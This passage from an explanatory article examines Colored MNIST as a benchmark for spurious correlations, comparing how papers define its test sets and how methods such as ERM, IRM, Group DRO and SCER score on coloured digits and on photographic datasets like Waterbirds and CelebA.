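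Their accuracies support this reading. ERM scored 100% on both aligned groups, 82.8% on ones in the colour of the eights and 3.7% on eights in the colour of the ones. MNIST's test set has 1,135 ones and 974 eights. If a share *q* of each digit is aligned, the average error is

$$(1-q)\,\frac{1135 \times 0.172 + 974 \times 0.963}{2109} = 0.537\,(1-q)$$

ERM's reported average accuracy of 76.3% corresponds to an error of 23.7%, so *q* is about 0.56. The accuracies of the paper's own method give the same value. A colour-only classifier would therefore score about 56% on this test set. Readers who rely on the stated 10% would expect it to score 10%, and would overestimate how strongly ERM's 76.3% counts against a colour shortcut.

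Park and colleagues describe their classes as zero and four against five and nine. They must mean 0 to 4 against 5 to 9, because they use 60,000 images, more than twice as many as MNIST has of the digits 0, 4, 5 and 9.

### The same behaviour, different scores

A classifier that always follows colour scores 20% on an uncorrelated test with five classes, 10% on the 2019 reversed test and 0% on a fully reversed test without label noise. Its behaviour is the same in all three, so raw scores from different versions of the test cannot be used to rank classifiers by their reliance on colour.

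A reader can make a rough comparison by working out where a score *A* lies between the two reference classifiers:

$$\text{position} = \frac{A - A_{\text{colour-only}}}{A_{\text{shape-only}} - A_{\text{colour-only}}}$$

In *Discovering Latent Groups*, ERM's average accuracy was 20.1%, a position of 0.00. ERM scored lower in the 2019 experiment, at 17.1%, but its position was higher, at 0.11. The 76.3% score on ones and eights has a position of 0.46.

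Like the accuracy it is calculated from, the position can result from guessing. Random guessing scores 50% on the 2019 reversed set, which gives a position of 0.62. On the five-class test it scores 20%, the same as following colour. The worst-group accuracy of 0.0% in *Discovering Latent Groups* rules out random guessing, but a network that gave every image the same answer would also score 20% on average and 0% in its worst group. Reliance on colour is far more likely, since colour matches the label in 99.5% of the training images and is easy to learn. Accuracy on the aligned images would distinguish the two, because a colour-only network would score 100% and a constant one 20%.

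Worst-group accuracy can also exaggerate how much a network relies on colour. ERM scored 3.7% on eights in the wrong colour but 82.8% on ones in the wrong colour, whereas a network that used only colour would fail on both. The four group scores are closer to those of a network that predicts 8 only when shape and colour both indicate an 8. That network would score 0% in its worst group even though it uses both cues.

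In the experiments of Park and colleagues, ERM's average accuracy on the reversed set rose from 31.9% to 50.7% as the training association strengthened from 90% to 99%. A stronger association makes colour a better cue in training, so accuracy would be expected to fall. But worst-group accuracy stayed between 8% and 10%, and the average varied by 7 to 13 points between runs. An average of about 50% with a very low worst group is consistent with a network that gives most images the same label. The researchers chose hyperparameters by worst-group accuracy, which may have favoured networks that learned little over those that followed colour completely.

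The training data matter as much as the test data when readers compare methods. Park and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 25.0% for IRM, below ERM's 30.9%. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, report 64.6% for IRM and 25.1% for ERM. A reader could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether IRM works on "Colored MNIST", depending on which paper they consult. Park and colleagues used training data with a single strength of association, so IRM had no difference between environments to use. Medina and colleagues extended the DomainBed code and drew equal numbers of images from each environment when they trained IRM.

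### How far a pass extends to other coloured digits

A method that passes at one strength of association may fail at another. Park and colleagues trained networks with several methods at four strengths and tested them all on a set with the association reversed. The table gives worst-group accuracies for methods including ReSample, which changes how often the network sees each kind of image, and SCER, the paper's own method.

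| Training | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 72.7% | 70.7% | 38.7% |
| LISA | 73.2% | 72.9% | 71.4% | 10.2% |
| ReSample | 72.2% | 70.8% | 70.7% | 45.4% |
| SCER | 73.6% | 73.0% | 72.8% | 56.0% |

At 80%, all four methods score within three points of the 75% maximum that label noise allows, so the test barely distinguishes them. At 99%, they range from 10.2% to 56.0%. The smallest combination of label and colour has 3,002 training images at 80% but only 138 at 99%, so methods that depend on those images have much less to learn from. When the researchers removed one combination from the training data, worst-group accuracy was 44.1% for Group DRO and 59.6% for SCER.

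SCER adds a penalty to Group DRO. It averages the network's internal features over each combination of label and colour. The difference between red and green images with the same label gives a colour direction, and the difference between labels within one colour gives a shape direction. The penalty discourages the last layer from using the colour direction and rewards it for using the shape direction. In the tests above, SCER used the colour of every training image, but it can also work without colour labels if another method infers the groups. The researchers tested this on training data with associations of 80% and 90%. Another method, EIIL, first divided the images into groups, which agreed with the real ones more than 95% of the time. SCER then reached an average accuracy of 72.6%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points.

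Label noise also affects whether a result carries over. Kamath and colleagues showed in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical version of IRM can learn a rule that depends on colour. A calculation with squared loss shows when this can happen. The two labels are −1 and 1. Shape indicates the wrong label with probability α, and colour does so with probability β, which differs between environments. The network's output is *a* times the label that shape indicates when colour indicates the same label, and *b* times that label when they disagree. If *b* is positive, the output follows shape when the two disagree.

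The practical penalty is zero when multiplying all the outputs by a common factor would not reduce the loss in any training environment. For squared loss, this requires

$$a^2 s + b^2(1-s) = a(1-\alpha-\beta) + b(\beta-\alpha), \qquad s = 1-\alpha-\beta+2\alpha\beta$$

where *s* is the share of images on which the cues agree. Both sides are linear in β, so a solution that satisfies the condition in two environments satisfies it in all of them. One solution is *a* = *b* = 1 − 2α, which uses only shape. Another is an output of zero for every image. If α is below about 0.146, there are two more, which satisfy

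$$a + b = \frac{1}{1-2\alpha} \qquad\text{and}\qquad a^2 + b^2 = 1$$

With 10% label noise, one of them is *a* = 0.96 and *b* = 0.29, which has zero penalty even though its output depends on colour. In training environments with colour-flip probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, its mean squared errors are 0.24 and 0.30, against 0.36 for the shape-only solution, so it achieves a lower training objective. On a reversed set with a flip probability of 0.9, its error rises to 0.76, while the shape-only error stays at 0.36.

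The 2019 recipe has 25% label noise, so these extra solutions do not exist there, at least for squared loss. IRM's success on that recipe is therefore weak evidence that it would work on cleaner data. Accuracy would not reveal the problem in this example either. Because *b* is positive, the network's answer always follows shape and colour changes only its confidence, so it scores 90% in every environment.

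Majumdar's version tests whether a network relies on colour even when colour predicts the label no better than shape does. Colour agrees with the label for 90% of the images in one half of the training data and 60% in the other, so the pooled agreement is 75%, the same as for shape. ERM therefore gains no accuracy by using colour instead of shape, whereas in the 2019 recipe it gains ten points. Its accuracy still fell sharply on the reversed set, and a plot of its features showed two clusters that matched the two colours. This suggests that the network relied on colour because colour was easier to learn, as Nam and colleagues argued for the ten-colour design.

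His training method requires the order in which the images were collected, but not the environment each one belongs to. It compares each image's features with those of the most similar earlier image that has the same label. A statistical test based on betting then checks whether the order is irrelevant, and its winnings grow if the features change over time. Training penalises those winnings. The comparison has to be made within each label because the share of red images changes only there. For label 1 it falls from 90% to 60%, so features that record colour increase the winnings. On the reversed set, the method performed about as well as IRM, which was trained with the division into environments.

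The method shares a limit with other training methods designed to find stable features. If the training colours vary only between shades of blue and green, a network can become insensitive to those changes and still respond to red. Testing it on other shades of blue and green would not reveal this.

Even with the same data and network, a comparison can depend on when training stops. Vasudeva and colleagues compared optimisers, the rules that use the loss to update the parameters. Muon splits each update of a weight matrix into components and makes them nearly equal in size, while more common optimisers let the strongest components dominate. In the coloured training images, the strongest components encode colour and weaker ones encode shape. All the optimisers reached nearly perfect accuracy on aligned images, but Muon was more accurate on conflicting ones, especially early in training.

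Their theory for a linear model with unequal class sizes gives a similar picture. In simplified form, gradient descent and the spectral rule behind Muon learn component *c* as follows after *t* steps of size η:

$$w_c^{\text{GD}}(t) \approx w_c^{*}\big(1-e^{-\eta s_c t}\big) \qquad\qquad w_c^{\text{spectral}}(t) = \min(\eta t,\; w_c^{*})$$

Here *w*\* is the final value and *s* is the strength of the component in the data. In an example with three classes, gradient descent is halfway to the final value after about 111 steps for the most common class and 213 for the rarest. The spectral rule reaches the final value for both classes within 80 steps, and gets there first for the rarest. Both rules reach the same solution in this model. A lead on conflicting images early in training may therefore come from learning shape faster, and need not last.

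### Do the rankings hold for photographs?

Park and colleagues compare 20 methods on coloured digits and three sets of photographs, and take many of the photograph results from earlier papers. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, which is correlated with gender in the training data. MetaShift contains cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. The table gives worst-group accuracies for seven of the methods. The digit classifiers were trained with an 80% association between colour and label.

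| Training | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 69.1% | 62.6% | 82.6% |
| IRM | 25.0% | 74.5% | 63.0% | 83.0% |
| MMD | 27.5% | 83.9% | 24.4% | 85.9% |
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 78.6% | 89.0% | 85.6% |
| PDE | 72.9% | 90.3% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| ElRep | 46.5% | 88.8% | 91.4% | 72.1% |
| SCER | 73.6% | 91.2% | 91.4% | 86.7% |

MMD makes feature distributions similar across environments. PDE begins training on a balanced subset of the data and gradually adds the rest. ElRep penalises large values in the network's last feature layer.

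Some methods rank very differently from one dataset to another. ElRep ties for first on CelebA but is eleventh on digits and last on MetaShift. MMD is second on MetaShift and last on CelebA. Anyone who chose between ElRep and Group DRO by their digit scores would pick the worse method for CelebA and Waterbirds.

Across all 20 methods, though, the digits predict the order of the methods on each set of photographs about as well as the other sets of photographs do, or better. A rank correlation is 1 if the methods come in the same order on two tests and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Between the digits and the photographs, it is 0.83 for CelebA, 0.65 for Waterbirds and 0.54 for MetaShift. Between the sets of photographs, it is 0.72 for Waterbirds and CelebA, 0.34 for Waterbirds and MetaShift, and 0.26 for CelebA and MetaShift.

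This only moderately supports using digits as a substitute. Seven methods score between 72.2% and 73.6% on digits, so their order is close to arbitrary. Much of the correlation comes from the wide gap between these seven and the methods below 35%. Digit scores can help separate methods that fail badly from those that do not, but they are little help in choosing among the successful ones.

Medina and colleagues, who used a ResNet-50 for every method, found a sharper reversal. IRM's worst-group accuracy was 39 points higher than ERM's on coloured digits and 61 points higher on Waterbirds. On the hardest version of Spawrious, a set of synthetic dog pictures whose backgrounds change between training and test, IRM scored 20 points lower than ERM (35.2% against 54.9%). The researchers balanced the environments for IRM but drew images at random for ERM, which may explain part of IRM's lead on the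 first two datasets, though it did not help IRM on Spawrious.

Photographic benchmarks have the same naming problem as the digit benchmarks. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 69.1% in the table above, but Medina and colleagues, who changed the proportions of the groups, report 23.7%. On CelebA, Park and colleagues report 62.6% for ERM and *Discovering Latent Groups* reports 40.3%, although both use splits of the same size. The CelebA gap probably comes from differences in training and model selection.

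Pretraining networks to classify photographs did not protect them against the colour shortcut. Two studies started from a ResNet-50 pretrained this way, and ERM's worst-group accuracy on digits was still 30.9% in Park and colleagues and 25.1% in Medina and colleagues. ResNet-50 is small by the standards of current vision models, so these results don't show how larger pretrained models would behave.

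### The dispute over the benchmark's relevance

The case against coloured digits is that the problem is artificial and the shift is extreme. Classifying red and green digits has no practical use, and anyone who needed to do it could convert the images to grey. In photographs, a misleading cue rarely goes from matching the label 85% of the time to matching it 10% of the time while everything else stays the same. The mild shifts studied by Miller and colleagues often do not change how models rank, and Zhang and colleagues found that methods that did well on digits did poorly on their medical data. Some researchers who use the digits also give them a limited role. Ye and colleagues, for example, use their test with ones and eights to demonstrate the idea, and base their main comparison on photographs, chest X-rays and text.

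The digits are useful for finding out why a method succeeds or fails. Park and colleagues changed only the strength of the association between colour and digit, and found that several methods stopped working at a strength somewhere between 95% and 99%. *Discovering Latent Groups* uses the colours to check a method that sends images it has misclassified to a separate branch of the network. Of the colour-conflicting digits, 83.7% ended up in the "hard" branch of their own class, which shows that the method had largely found the groups without being given group labels.

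Knowing the cause can also cast doubt on the explanation for a good score. eX2L, the method of Medina and colleagues, trains one network to predict the label and another to predict the misleading cue. Heat maps show which parts of the image each network uses, and a penalty on their overlap pushes the first network to use different parts from the second. This makes sense when the cue is in a separate part of the image, such as a lake behind a bird. In DomainBed-style digits, however, colour and shape are in the same strokes, so the first network cannot avoid colour by using a different part of the image.

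The best version of eX2L nevertheless had the highest worst-group accuracy on digits, 67.6%, probably partly because the researchers drew equal numbers of images from each combination of label and colour. This removes the association between label and colour from the training data, so ERM could learn shape from it without heat maps. Group DRO, with the same sampling, scored 63.8%, so the overlap penalty may account for only a few points. There would be less reason to doubt the penalty's contribution to a good score on Waterbirds, where the cue and the object are in different places.

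The digits also make the solution unusually simple because colour never affects the right answer. Majumdar tested his method on a simulated robot that had to pick up a red block and place it in a bowl. The colours of the table and the bowl varied slightly across 300 training demonstrations and much more in the test. The part of the system that places the block failed after ordinary training, and his method made it more robust. The part that picks up the block was unaffected because it relied on the block's red colour, which never changed. Removing all colour from the robot's camera images would have removed this legitimate cue.

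In this task, a network should ignore the colour of the table but may use the colour of the block, so an evaluator has to repaint them separately. The new colours also have to cover the colour changes that could occur in use. In Majumdar's experiment, the table and bowl had no red component in training or in the test. Good performance in that test is evidence that the robot can cope with new mixtures of blue and green, but a red table would need a separate test.
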